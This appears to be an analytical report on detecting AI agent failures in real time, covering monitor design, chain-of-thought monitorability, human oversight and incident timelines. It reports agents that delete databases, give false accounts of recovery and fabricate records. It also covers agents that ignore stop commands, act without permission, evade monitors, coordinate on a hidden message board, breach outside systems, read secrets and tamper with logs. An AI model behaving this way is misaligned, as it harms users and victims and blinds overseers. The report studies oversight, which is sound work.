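It is hard to tell how many companies already monitor their agents live. Digitalisation World's *The role of observability in the evolution of agentic AI* reports a Dynatrace survey in which 70% of organisations said they used monitoring software for real-time insight into agents' behaviour. Dynatrace sells such software, so it benefits if monitoring looks normal and necessary. An organisation could also give the same survey answer if nobody watched its dashboard, so the figure is weak evidence of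 how many could stop a failing agent.

### A cheap check before an expensive one

OpenAI's system runs a light check first so that it doesn't have to read everything closely. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, does the same with its "constitutional classifiers", which check a model's outputs for content that breaks its policies. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic cut the added computation from 23% to about 1%. It now runs a light check on all traffic and a more intensive analysis only on the small share that the light check flags.

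These classifiers detect prohibited content, not agent failures in general. A refund on the wrong order contains nothing prohibited, so they wouldn't flag it. But the same two-stage design can work for other kinds of monitors.

The saving is easy to calculate. Let *c*₁ be the cost of the cheap check and *c*₂ the cost of the expensive one, both as a share of the agent's own computing cost. If the cheap check passes on a share *q* of the activity, the added cost is:

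$$C = c_1 + q\,c_2$$

For example, suppose the expensive check adds 23% when it reads everything, the cheap check adds 0.5%, and the cheap check flags 2% of activity. The total is then 0.5% + 0.02 × 23%, or just under 1%. (Only the 23% comes from Anthropic's reported figures.)

Using two stages can also reduce false alarms. Suppose that, in the service with 100,000 runs a day, of which 100 fail, the cheap check flags 90 of the failing runs and 1,998 (2%) of the healthy ones. The expensive check then confirms 90% of the flagged failures and wrongly confirms 5% of the flagged healthy runs. Staff receive 81 correct alerts and about 100 false ones, so the precision is 45%, compared with 8.7% for the single monitor described earlier.

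Using two checks misses more failures, 19 a day compared with 5 for the single monitor. The example may also overstate the second check's accuracy. Healthy runs that the first check wrongly flags tend to be unusual, and the second may wrongly flag them too.

The more thorough second check normally examines only the runs that the first check flags, so it can't catch failures that the first check passes. In the wrong-order refund, the model may not detect anything odd and the tool call is valid, so the case might never reach the second check, which could compare the complaint with the two orders. The shop can get around this by sending every refund above a certain amount straight to the second check.

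OpenAI estimates that its multi-stage monitoring system adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it monitors, and says the figure varies a lot between kinds of work. The system's investigators read long sequences of tool calls and reasoning, which probably takes more computing than checking outputs for prohibited content. At 20%, a deployer that spends $10,000 a month on its model would pay another $2,000 for monitoring. It shouldn't expect to pay only 1%, or $100, for this kind of monitoring.

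### Results from OpenAI's own agents

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI gave staff access, then paused it because the model took unwanted actions that earlier tests hadn't caught. The company concluded that checking one action at a time wasn't enough, so it built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and looks for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary.

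To test the monitor, OpenAI rebuilt a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran the model in them again. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. This is encouraging, but the account doesn't give the number of cases or the recall. The reruns also didn't reproduce the original runs exactly, because the model doesn't behave the same way every time and OpenAI couldn't rebuild every environment perfectly.

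The severity judgement is also open to question. One of the missed actions was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop on that machine. It did no damage because it timed out before it ran. Had it run on a machine doing important work, it could have caused serious damage.

OpenAI restored limited access and reported several weeks later that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. This may be partly because OpenAI also retrained the model to remember instructions better over long runs. The company set the first version of the safeguards conservatively and has since tuned them to interrupt less. The account doesn't include how many false alarms the conservative version raised or how much the tuning reduced recall.

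The Astra release comes closest to giving a figure for alert volume. OpenAI reports that in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is only a ratio, so it could mean a fall from 20 flags to 10 or from 2,000 to 1,000, and those volumes would require very different numbers of reviewers.

Astra may behave better, as OpenAI's other tests suggest. But it also writes less reasoning text for a monitor to read, so some of the fall could come from misbehaviour that the monitor no longer detects.

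### Reasoning text as a signal

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. This text can reveal a failure that the tool call doesn't show. For example, before refunding the wrong order, the shop's agent might write, "I can't tell which order she means, so I'll use the latest one." The refund call would look normal, but a monitor that read this sentence could hold the payment.

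OpenAI's early evidence for this approach came from coding tasks in which models sometimes got a high score without doing the work. *CoT Monitoring* used one language model to read another's reasoning and look for this cheating. This worked far better than reading actions and outputs alone, and the weaker GPT-4o could monitor the stronger o3-mini. Because a small monitor costs less to run, a deployer can afford to check more of an agent's work. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) also describes reasoning text as potentially a much better signal than actions and outputs.

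The signal became weaker in Astra. To measure it, OpenAI gives a model a task and then asks a second model, the monitor, a question about what the first one did. In some tests, researchers add a hint to the task and the monitor has to work out whether the hint changed the answer. In others, the monitor has to predict something about the result, such as whether the model cheated. The monitor sees the reasoning text alone, the actions alone, or everything. Its score combines recall with the false-alarm rate:

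$$\text{score} = \text{recall}\times(1-\text{false-alarm rate})$$

A monitor scores zero if it flags everything or nothing. The score is useful for comparing models, but it doesn't account for how rare failures are. A monitor with 90% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate scores 0.81 and would still overwhelm the shop's reviewers with false alerts.

With GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor, OpenAI compared Astra's results with Sol's:

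| What the monitor reads | Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Reasoning text only | Lower at most lengths of reasoning |
| Actions only | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths of output |

OpenAI attributes most of the decline to shorter reasoning text that leaves out or weakens the evidence a monitor needs. Astra also produces empty or nearly empty reasoning more often. Much of the gap closed when the researchers compared longer texts of equal length, but it remained in a test of destructive actions and one set of health questions. In the health questions, the added material influenced Astra's answers, but its reasoning appeared to justify them independently of that material.

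Comparing texts of equal length understates the decline a deployer would see. At medium effort, Astra writes much less than Sol, and its score for reasoning text was lower in almost every test. A deployer that upgraded from Sol to Astra and kept that setting would therefore give its monitor less information.

The improvement when monitors read only actions doesn't make up for this. Some of it is real, because Astra's final answers in a few tests were more open about what had influenced them, but some came from errors the monitor made about Sol. Across these tests, monitors that read only actions still did substantially worse than monitors that also read the reasoning.

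AISI's tests suggest that Astra needs written reasoning less than earlier models did, which is a further reason for concern. AISI measured how hard a maths problem each model could solve without writing any reasoning, rating difficulty by how long a problem takes to solve. Astra reached 30.9 minutes and Sol 3.6. AISI cautioned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result. AISI also found Astra's written reasoning generally understandable, but more compressed than Sol's and with more unclear phrases.

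Text logs may not capture all of the reasoning of OpenAI's Astra model. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) describes a method called recurrent depth, which saves computing power but leaves part of the model's reasoning outside natural language. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) reports experts' concern that the model does less of its thinking "out loud". If these reports are right, a deployer can't recover the missing reasoning by storing more text.

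OpenAI also found that Astra can sometimes evade monitors, mostly when testers instruct it to. The company says it won't accept a further decline in monitoring beyond a certain limit unless it has new ways to show that the model behaves well in unfamiliar situations. It names monitoring activations as one alternative to reading reasoning text. For now, that would help OpenAI more than the shop, which has no access to the activations.

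Even full reasoning text needs careful interpretation, because a model's account of its own steps can be incomplete or wrong, as researchers at Data & Society, a research institute, warn in a study of human oversight. A monitor can still use the text if it treats suspicious and reassuring statements differently. For example, it has good reason to hold a payment when the agent writes that it is guessing which order to refund, but it still has to check the order when the agent writes that it has already done so carefully.

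### What oversight asks of people

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a Data & Society study, argues that a pause button is not enough for people to intervene usefully. They need to know what the agent can do, see what it is doing and have enough control to change it. Passi and Singh say that the agent products they observed tend to provide ways to intervene but neglect the knowledge people need to use them.

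The study draws on interviews and on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where a team tests agents such as Claude Code and Codex on routine analysis of fruit-fly behaviour. The team sets a task, runs the agent and then examines the output and trace, rather than watching the agent continuously. The study is therefore good evidence about how hard an agent's work is to check, but much weaker evidence about how staff cope with live alerts.

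In one task, an agent had to compare how fast flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated averages for each fly and then averaged those across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. By chance, that fly's speed was close to the group's average, so the result fell within the allowed range and the agent passed. The team discovered the mistake only when it reviewed how the agent had reached the answer, and a live check of the output would have missed it too.

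Another task shows what a useful live check might look like. The agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging through the air. The lead researcher plotted the positions of the left and right front legs over a couple of seconds. A walking fly alternates its legs, so if the two lines don't move in opposite directions, something is wrong with the data. An expert can see that at a glance, without reading the agent's trace.

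Some errors don't show up in the plot, though. Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB numbers them from one, so if an agent moves data between them without correcting for this, every label shifts by one video frame. The code runs without an error, and the plot still looks plausible.

Passi and Singh recommend building displays around the few signs that would help a person recognise a failure in time. They say many products instead show whatever the system can easily provide, such as a scrolling log of tool calls. In the shop, a log would show a valid order number and a successful refund. A clerk would learn much more from a screen that showed the customer's words, "my kettle arrived broken", next to the agent's pending refund for a toaster.

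Reading the full trace is rarely practical. Passi and Singh describe a test in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, was asked which two US presidential birthplaces are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, a person would need 30 minutes to read them, the full time OpenAI allows its teams to clear a critical alert. Automated investigators could shorten the reading by pointing to suspicious steps, but the reviewer would then depend on their choice of steps.

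Reviewers' attention is also limited. Passi and Singh argue that reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people grow complacent when nearly everything goes well. False alarms add to the problem. Srikumar and Nguyen point to cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and 71% of staff in security operations centres report burnout. The job is different, but people reviewing agents would face similar conditions if most alerts were false.

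The reviewer may also need expertise that a security analyst doesn't have. In Srikumar and Nguyen's bank example, the reviewer has to decide whether an agent's judgement about a client was defensible or discriminatory. The earlier estimate of reviewer-hours was based on five minutes per alert, which seems too short for a decision like that.

### Who can stop the agent

At OpenAI, the safety, security and research teams can pause internal training and tests. For the long-running model, the monitor can automatically pause a session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if it was a false alarm.

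OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for customers. The monitor automatically stops activity that may be unauthorised. People using ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, may then have to review the action before the task continues. If a customer's own software calls the model, the task stops. OpenAI warns that this will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks and tasks that don't appear to involve cybersecurity.

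Stopping an agent automatically is fast, but the deployer has to plan for it. Suppose the provider's monitor stops the shop's agent after it refunds the customer but before it emails her a confirmation. If the shop's software restarts the task from the beginning, the agent may refund her again. The shop therefore needs its own list of completed actions and a clerk who can finish the work.

A user who is asked to review a paused task knows what they wanted, which helps them catch a mistake such as a wrong order. But they may not understand what a technical command would do, and they probably want the task finished. They may also have no way of knowing about harm to someone else, such as a customer whose data the agent is about to expose.

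Passi and Singh recommend that organisations decide in advance who can halt an agent, revoke its credentials, inspect its trace or demand that it repeat the work. If the shop halts one run, other runs can continue making the same mistake, whereas revoking the agent's access to the payment service stops every refund, including the correct ones. Neither action recovers refunds already paid.

Passi and Singh also want staff to have paid time and training for oversight. They warn that without these, a worker can become a "moral crumple zone", blamed for a failure they had little power to prevent. Response time also depends on who has the authority to act. If the night clerk can read the alerts but only a manager can switch off refunds, the shop's response time includes the time it takes to reach the manager.

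## What incident reports show about detection

OpenAI has targets for how quickly its staff should react when an agent goes wrong. Incident reports show how quickly people have reacted so far and what happened to the alerts. Few such reports exist, and the most detailed one concerns a test that got out of control, not a product.

### The incidents side by side

The table covers the same questions for each incident. The intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, has two rows because Hugging Face and OpenAI noticed it separately. A dash marks an answer that isn't firmly established.

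| Incident | Setting | Began | First noticed | Signal | Stopped | Could not be undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit's coding agent deletes a database | Product in use | July 2025 | By 18 July, by the user | — | Too late to prevent the deletion | Lost time (the user recovered the data) |
| OpenClaw agent deletes a user's emails | Personal use | — | During the deletions, by the user | The deletions | When the user ended the process | — |
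| Agent's advice exposes data at Meta | Internal use | March 2026 | — | — | About two hours after the exposure began | Anything staff had already read |
| Intrusion at Hugging Face, as seen there | Evaluation by OpenAI | 11 July 2026 | By about 13 July, by the victim's monitor | Several security signals combined | 13 or 16 July (accounts differ) | Copying of code and some data |
| The same intrusion, as seen at OpenAI | Evaluation by OpenAI | 11 July 2026 | 19 July, by OpenAI's security monitor | Unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Staff began stopping runs 5.5 hours after the alert | Also, agents read 956 of OpenAI's secrets |
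| Anthropic's models breach outside systems | Evaluations | April 2026 | By 30 July | — | — | — |
| OpenAI agent opens non-public Medicare files | — | 18 June 2026 | August | — | — | — |

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal cybersecurity test. According to OpenAI's technical report, much of the activity came from a research model that the company never intended to release, and OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have also said their models hacked real systems during testing before release. (Meta's test is separate from its March incident, in which staff were using an agent for ordinary work.) These tests are good evidence about how staff handle alerts, but not about how often agents sold to customers hack real systems.

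### When the user notices first

Replit sells a coding agent that writes and runs software. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, was using it to build a prototype on top of a contacts database. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) recounts that the agent did well enough for eight days and then deleted 1,206 records of executives on the ninth. Lemkin had set limits beforehand and written the important ones in capital letters.

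The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't get the data back. His posts of 18 July, reproduced in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue*, report that answer and then say that the rollback, which restores an earlier copy of the database, worked after all. Lemkin suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or lacked information about the recovery options, according to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025). NDTV reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said afterwards that the product kept backups and could restore them with one click.

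Lemkin could still restore the data, but he had to find that out for himself. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on the data. A user who discovers a failure needs to know quickly what they can undo, and the agent that caused the failure is a poor source for that information.

The agent had also created about 4,000 fake user records. Huang writes that it did so to cover the damage, though that motive would be hard to prove. Fake records can hide a loss whatever the motive, so a monitor that checked only whether the database still contained many names would have missed the loss.

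In another of Huang's cases, early detection barely helped. A researcher at Meta had given OpenClaw, an AI agent, access to her email and told it to suggest deletions but not act until she agreed. The agent's memory system dropped that instruction, and it began deleting messages in bulk. She noticed almost at once and sent several stop commands from her phone, but the agent kept going until she ended the process by hand. The response took long because her first method of stopping the agent didn't work. A stop command sent as a message works only if the model follows it, whereas ending the process shuts down the software that carries out the model's calls.

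Huang argues that these cases show a problem with checking individual operations, since each step can look acceptable while the steps together produce an outcome nobody authorised. This argument fits the split laptop order from earlier very well, but Huang's own examples less well. Deleting production data during a freeze and deleting any email before the user had agreed were each wrong as single actions, so a blocking check on deletions could have stopped both agents.

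Huang also describes an Amazon coding tool that decided to "delete and recreate" a cloud environment, which led to a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud business. The length of the outage doesn't show how long detection took, because operators usually notice an outage quickly and most of the 13 hours probably went to finding the cause and repairing the damage.

### Two hours at Meta

In March 2026 an engineer at Meta posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a colleague used an AI agent to analyse it. The agent then answered without permission, according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, which draws on a report by The Information. An employee followed the advice, and for over two hours engineers could see company and user data they were not authorised to see. Meta rated the incident "Sev 1", the second-highest level on its internal scale. *Meta AI agent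 exposes sensitive data in internal leak* (Knowles, 2026) reports that Meta said the data did not leak outside the company.

The two hours reported for the Meta incident may include more than the detection delay. Srikumar and Nguyen write that the agent exposed the data for two hours before anyone caught it, but Knowles writes that the incident lasted about two hours, which would include the time staff took to close the access. A faster monitor would have helped Meta a lot if nobody noticed for 110 minutes, but hardly at all if someone noticed after ten minutes and the team spent the rest of the time working out which permissions to reverse. It isn't clear which happened, or who noticed first.

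The agent failed when it answered without permission, before any data was exposed. The data became visible only when an employee acted on the answer, so a check that could block the agent's reply would have been early enough to prevent the exposure. After the reply, a monitor that followed only the agent would have had little chance of detecting the exposure, because the employee made the harmful change. The agent's trace would contain technical advice, possibly plausible, and nothing about the data. Meta would have needed a monitor on the data itself, such as one that raises an alert when many employees suddenly gain access.

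### Warnings at OpenAI before the intrusion

OpenAI's staff noticed signs of trouble at least three times before the agents reached Hugging Face. OpenAI's report gives the dates:

| Date in 2026 | What staff or monitors noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | Agents were still exchanging messages in June |
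| 27 June | A security monitor flagged a scan of the internal network | Responders traced the scan to a cyber test, and on-call staff advised that stopping the test wasn't required |
| 5 July | Monitors raised an alert after a shared server failed | Responders found that agents had gained administrator control, took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials |

The monitor raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion. The responders correctly identified the test that was causing the activity but let it continue.

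This may be because the agents were taking a hacking test. They were supposed to probe computers, so a network scan was much weaker evidence of a failure than it would be from the shop's refund agent. In the terms used earlier, f₀ and f₁ were close together for that signal. But the responders also learned that the agents were using a shared server as a message board, which is harder to explain as part of the assignment.

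On 5 July staff repaired the server's weaknesses and reported one to the software's maker. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents had reached the internet again by just after midnight on 8 July. The repair had not stopped the agents from trying to get out, and they found another hole.

OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't know about the message board at that time, or didn't grasp its importance. An internal team had seen it in May and responders had come across it on 27 June, but the information hadn't reached the people who could decide to stop the tests. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

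### The weekend at Hugging Face

The agents first obtained data from Hugging Face's production systems at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, according to OpenAI's timeline. Within 26 minutes, they had posted working credentials from those systems on their message board. They downloaded private source code at 00:50 on Monday, about 44 hours after the first breach.

Someone at Hugging Face would have had to respond in under half an hour to keep the first credentials from spreading. They had most of the weekend to protect the source code. Hugging Face later revoked the credentials, but it can't take back a copy of its code.

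Hugging Face's monitor detected the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company uses a language model to sort its security data, and that combining several signals revealed the intrusion. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* adds that the system then failed to alert the on-call team. That account is second-hand, but it fits with Hugging Face's later change to make sure that a serious signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. So the finding apparently reached nobody until late in the weekend or after it.

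The signals were also individually weak. SANS, a security training organisation, describes the agents' early probing as low-confidence signals, each below the threshold for escalation. It recommends decoys, such as fake credentials that no legitimate user has reason to use. A single use of a decoy is conclusive, so the monitor doesn't need to add up weak signals over a whole weekend.

Sources disagree about when Hugging Face stopped the intrusion. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, writes that Hugging Face cut the agents' access on 13 July, while Tech Trenches dates containment to 16 July. The earlier date is more likely because Hugging Face wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected and responded to the intrusion "earlier this week", and OpenAI's timeline has no activity at Hugging Face after 13 July.

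Even then, Hugging Face didn't know whose agents they were. It first tried to analyse the more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial language models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained attack commands. It then switched to an open model on its own computers, and says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. A victim without such a model ready might have taken much longer to work out which systems the agents had touched.

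### How OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI didn't yet know its own agents were responsible.

OpenAI's investigation started with an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, just over eight days after the agents first breached Hugging Face. OpenAI's monitor had flagged unusual activity by the agents inside OpenAI's own systems, and the report states that this activity played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion.

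OpenAI made the connection on 20 July by comparing records, as someone had to do with the shop and its payment company. Its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials and had found the name of one of OpenAI's servers in its own investigation. It might have made the connection from that name anyway, though perhaps later.

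The slow response on 19 July gave agents time to read 956 secrets from OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. The agents read the secrets at 14:43, but responders didn't begin stopping the test runs until 17:37, 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. OpenAI later set a target of pausing critical activity within an hour of a flag. Meeting that target would have stopped the runs more than an hour and a half before the secrets were read, provided staff had classed the alert as critical and could halt the runs quickly.

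The exact time OpenAI stopped the agents is also unclear. OpenAI reported shutting down all work with that family of models by 23 July, but then found and shut down another version on 29 July. The "time to stop" for a large group of agents therefore depends on whether it is measured to the first run that staff halted or the last.

### Would newer monitors have raised the alarm earlier?

OpenAI says its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents had been leaving messages for one another since May, and a monitor that read their reasoning would have had plenty of evidence. But OpenAI expanded this monitor after the incident, so it knew what kind of behaviour to look for. A fair test would use failures that the monitor's developers hadn't studied. The report also doesn't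 give the monitor's false-alarm rate, which could be high in a hacking test with many agents.

Some of OpenAI's other evidence is weaker. OpenAI says its product safeguards would have flagged the agents' work in this test as unsafe, but the assignment was to hack, so the safeguards would presumably also have flagged agents that stayed within the rules. To detect the failure, a monitor had to distinguish permitted hacking from hacking outside the test. OpenAI's "auto-review" mode, in which a second model checks risky tool calls before they run, comes closer to doing this. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested.

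Paging someone earlier also helps only if that person stops the agent, and on 27 June staff left the agents running. OpenAI's newer rule of pausing when in doubt is meant to prevent this, but it may still fail if the team thinks the behaviour is normal for the test and clears the alert.

### Who noticed, and what happened to the record

In the incidents where the source of the first alert is known, it was a user or a general security monitor. None of those alerts is known to have come from a monitor built to follow an agent's run. Most of these agents may not have had such a monitor, so the incidents don't show that these monitors fail.

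In the Hugging Face case, the victim noticed the problem about six days before the operator did. Victims seem likely to notice first whenever an agent does its damage in someone else's systems. The operator has the agent's trace, but the victim sees symptoms such as missing data or strange logins and has more reason to look into them. An operator could shorten the delay without building a better monitor by giving outsiders an easy way to report odd behaviour by its agents.

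Useful records often existed already. Replit had a backup, but Lemkin had to ignore the agent's advice in order to use it. OpenAI had alerts and a team that had seen the message board, but staff who read the alerts underestimated them. Hugging Face had an automated finding that apparently never reached the person on duty. The delay in each case came partly from how people handled these records, and more logging would have done little to prevent that.

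That conclusion depends heavily on the records being reliable, and agents can interfere with them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on an outside inquiry into the OpenAI agents by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. About 1,200 agents were involved, and according to Greenblatt (2026), their attempts to trick the test's scoring software included trying to tamper with logs. SANS warns that Hugging Face's responders also had to separate real evidence from the agents' monologues and from test code that looked like attack software. Dubach's start time for the campaign, 02:28 UTC on 9 July, is therefore the time of the first action that Hugging Face could recover, and there may have been earlier ones.

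### Why these delays aren't typical

An incident report requires that somebody noticed the incident, so failures that nobody has noticed are missing. This makes detection look faster than it is. Suppose ten failures start on the first day of every month. People find five of them after one month and the other five after ten months, so the true average delay is 5.5 months. By the end of the first year, people would have found 55 of the quick ones and only 10 of the slow ones:

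$$\frac{55\times 1+10\times 10}{65}\approx 2.4\text{ months}$$

The average delay among known failures would be less than half the true average, and 55 of the year's 120 failures would still be unknown. Failures that nobody ever finds would widen the gap further.

An opposite bias makes detection look slower than it is, because the quickest detections rarely become public incidents. If the shop's monitor blocks a $400 refund before the money leaves, no customer complains and no journalist writes about it. Nobody knows which bias is larger, so an average of the delays in the table would not be a reliable estimate of the typical delay.

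Newsworthy cases are also more likely to appear in public reports. Lemkin runs a well-known business community, and Replit's chief executive replied to his post in public. A less prominent customer might have sent the same complaint to a support address. The type of failure also affects whether a case becomes public. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation in the reliability tests by Rabanser and colleagues, but none of the incidents in the table is a wrong refund. Companies may have thousands of these errors for every break-in without any being reported publicly.

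Incident databases have the same biases and can add errors. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that builds entries from news articles and labels its summaries as AI-generated. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to permanent data loss, although Lemkin got his data back. OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026) attributes the exposure partly to OpenClaw, apparently confusing it with the incident of the deleted emails. These databases are reasonable for finding cases, but a researcher who wants detection times has to go back to the original accounts, which may not include them either. Srikumar and Nguyen, for example, mention failures in Perplexity's Comet browser and Microsoft 365 Copilot but don't say when each began or when anyone noticed.

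The date a company discloses an incident is often the easiest to find, but it can be a poor guide to when anyone detected the incident. OpenAI (2026) published its first notice about the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July, ten days after the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion after about two days, and OpenAI's relevant alert came after eight. The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the intrusion. Any of these dates could be used to calculate "time to detection".

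Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the models breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The earliest breach was in April, and Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July, three to four months later. The detection delay was at most that long, because Anthropic must have known about the breaches before it disclosed them.

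The Medicare case shows the same gap. An OpenAI agent opened non-public Medicare files on 18 June 2026. OpenAI learned of it in August, six to eleven weeks later, and told the Australian government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the files were opened. The dates alone don't show whether a monitor, an employee or someone outside the company found the problem, or whether the agent was in a test.

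Most of what is known about how companies respond to alerts also comes from the companies themselves. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, although their report gives its scope as 26 June to 13 July. Both periods end before the alert of 19 July, so the account of OpenAI's slow response that day relies on OpenAI's own report. That report is fairly candid about the company's mistakes, which makes it more credible. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* called the terms of access "extremely restrictive" and asked for the kind of access that US transport accident investigators have.

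METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of serious misbehaviour by agents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, these would establish which models and safeguards were involved, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether the developer's planned fixes address the cause. A full investigation could take weeks or months, and METR suggests investigators could publish the basic facts sooner by doing a narrower one. If those facts included the time of the first signal, who received it and what they decided, researchers could compare detection delays across companies without piecing them together from news reports.

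## What voluntary guidance asks for

Non-profits, universities and government bodies have published voluntary guidance for companies that use AI agents. Most of it recommends close oversight of agents that can do serious or permanent damage. It is much less specific about how quickly and accurately monitoring has to work.

### Partnership on AI's framework

On 11 September 2025, Partnership on AI published the guidance that deals most directly with real-time failure detection. Its authors include academics, policy researchers, and staff of OpenAI, Microsoft and GitHub, which might have to pay for monitoring.

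The framework ranks agents by how much they can influence their digital environment and concentrates on levels 3 to 5. At these levels, an agent acts on its own over several steps, so it can add new errors to the language model's, and the errors can compound. The shop's refund agent seems to fit. If it picks the wrong order, it refunds that order and then emails the customer about it. An agent that only reads a meeting transcript and writes a summary has no later steps in which a mistake could compound.

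Partnership on AI then uses three factors to judge how robust the detection should be. Stakes are how serious the consequences of a failure could be. Reversibility is how easily someone can correct or undo a failure. Affordances are what the agent's design lets it do, such as choosing its own tools or keeping a memory between sessions. The table applies these factors to both agents.

| Factor | Refund agent | Meeting summariser |
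|---|---|---|
| Stakes | High: it reads customers' data, and its emails could create legal liability | Low for most meetings |
| Reversibility | Low: it sends payments and emails | High while the summary is a draft |
| Affordances | Narrow: three predefined tools | Narrow: it reads one text and writes another |

The refund agent clearly needs more monitoring, but some cases are harder to classify. Partnership on AI lists summarising as a low-stakes task and access to sensitive personal data as high-stakes. Summarising a meeting about which staff to dismiss fits both categories. The deployer should probably treat this task as high-stakes, because leaking the notes would do the same harm whatever the task is called.

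The refund is also hard to classify. Partnership on AI lists financial transactions as irreversible, but lists actions through another company's service as reversible if that service allows them to be undone under some conditions. The shop's payment service lets the shop cancel a refund within ten minutes, so the refund fits both descriptions. Knowing the ten-minute deadline is more useful here than knowing the category.

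*Can You Undo It?* (2026) offers a finer classification, sorting tool calls into five classes, R0 to R4, by how the deployer could recover from them. By default, its software requests confirmation for calls in R2 to R4 and leaves the deployer's existing rules in force for R0 and R1. The software doesn't carry out any recovery itself, so the deployer has to supply the backups and the commands that restore them. If the shop's backup doesn't work, a deletion labeled "reversible" can't be undone.

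Even an action that the shop can later make up for may do harm first. If the agent mistakenly charges a customer $400 and the shop refunds her three days later, she may already have missed her rent. *Can You Undo It?* therefore treats reversibility as an addition to limits on severity and authority, not a replacement for them.

Partnership on AI's layers of checks would also differ between the two agents. For the refund agent, the shop could check whether the plan includes a refund when the customer asked for a replacement, check the amount before the payment goes out, and look for repeated refunds across the run. For the summariser, one check at the end would probably be enough, such as comparing the names and dates in the summary with those in the transcript.

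Partnership on AI also draws on safety-critical industries. In the car industry, engineers rate a hazard by its severity, by exposure (how often the dangerous situation comes up) and by controllability (whether the driver can still avoid the harm). For the wrong-order refund, severity is the $40, exposure is the share of customers with two recent orders, and controllability is whether anyone can cancel the payment in time. The shop does badly on controllability because the clerk sees a normal confirmation, whereas a driver usually notices when the brakes fail.

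A backup system is useful only if something detects that the main one has failed and switches over. If the shop kept clerks ready to take over from the agent, they could help after a tool error but not after a silent failure, because no signal would reach them.

Partnership on AI also warns that monitoring can cost about as much as deploying the agent, and that poorly calibrated monitoring may overwhelm people or miss critical failures. OpenAI later estimated that its own monitoring takes about 20% extra computing, which is more encouraging but leaves out reviewers' time.

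### The Berkeley profile and NIST's framework

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) is voluntary guidance for organisations that develop or use any kind of AI. It has four functions. Govern covers who is responsible for what, Map covers what the system is for and whom it affects, Measure covers how to assess the risks, and Manage covers what to do about them. Each function contains numbered items, and a "profile" adapts them to a particular use.

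In February 2026, the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, published a profile for agents by Nada Madkour, Jessica Newman and four co-authors. PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) reports their view that guidance centred on the model doesn't deal adequately with agents.

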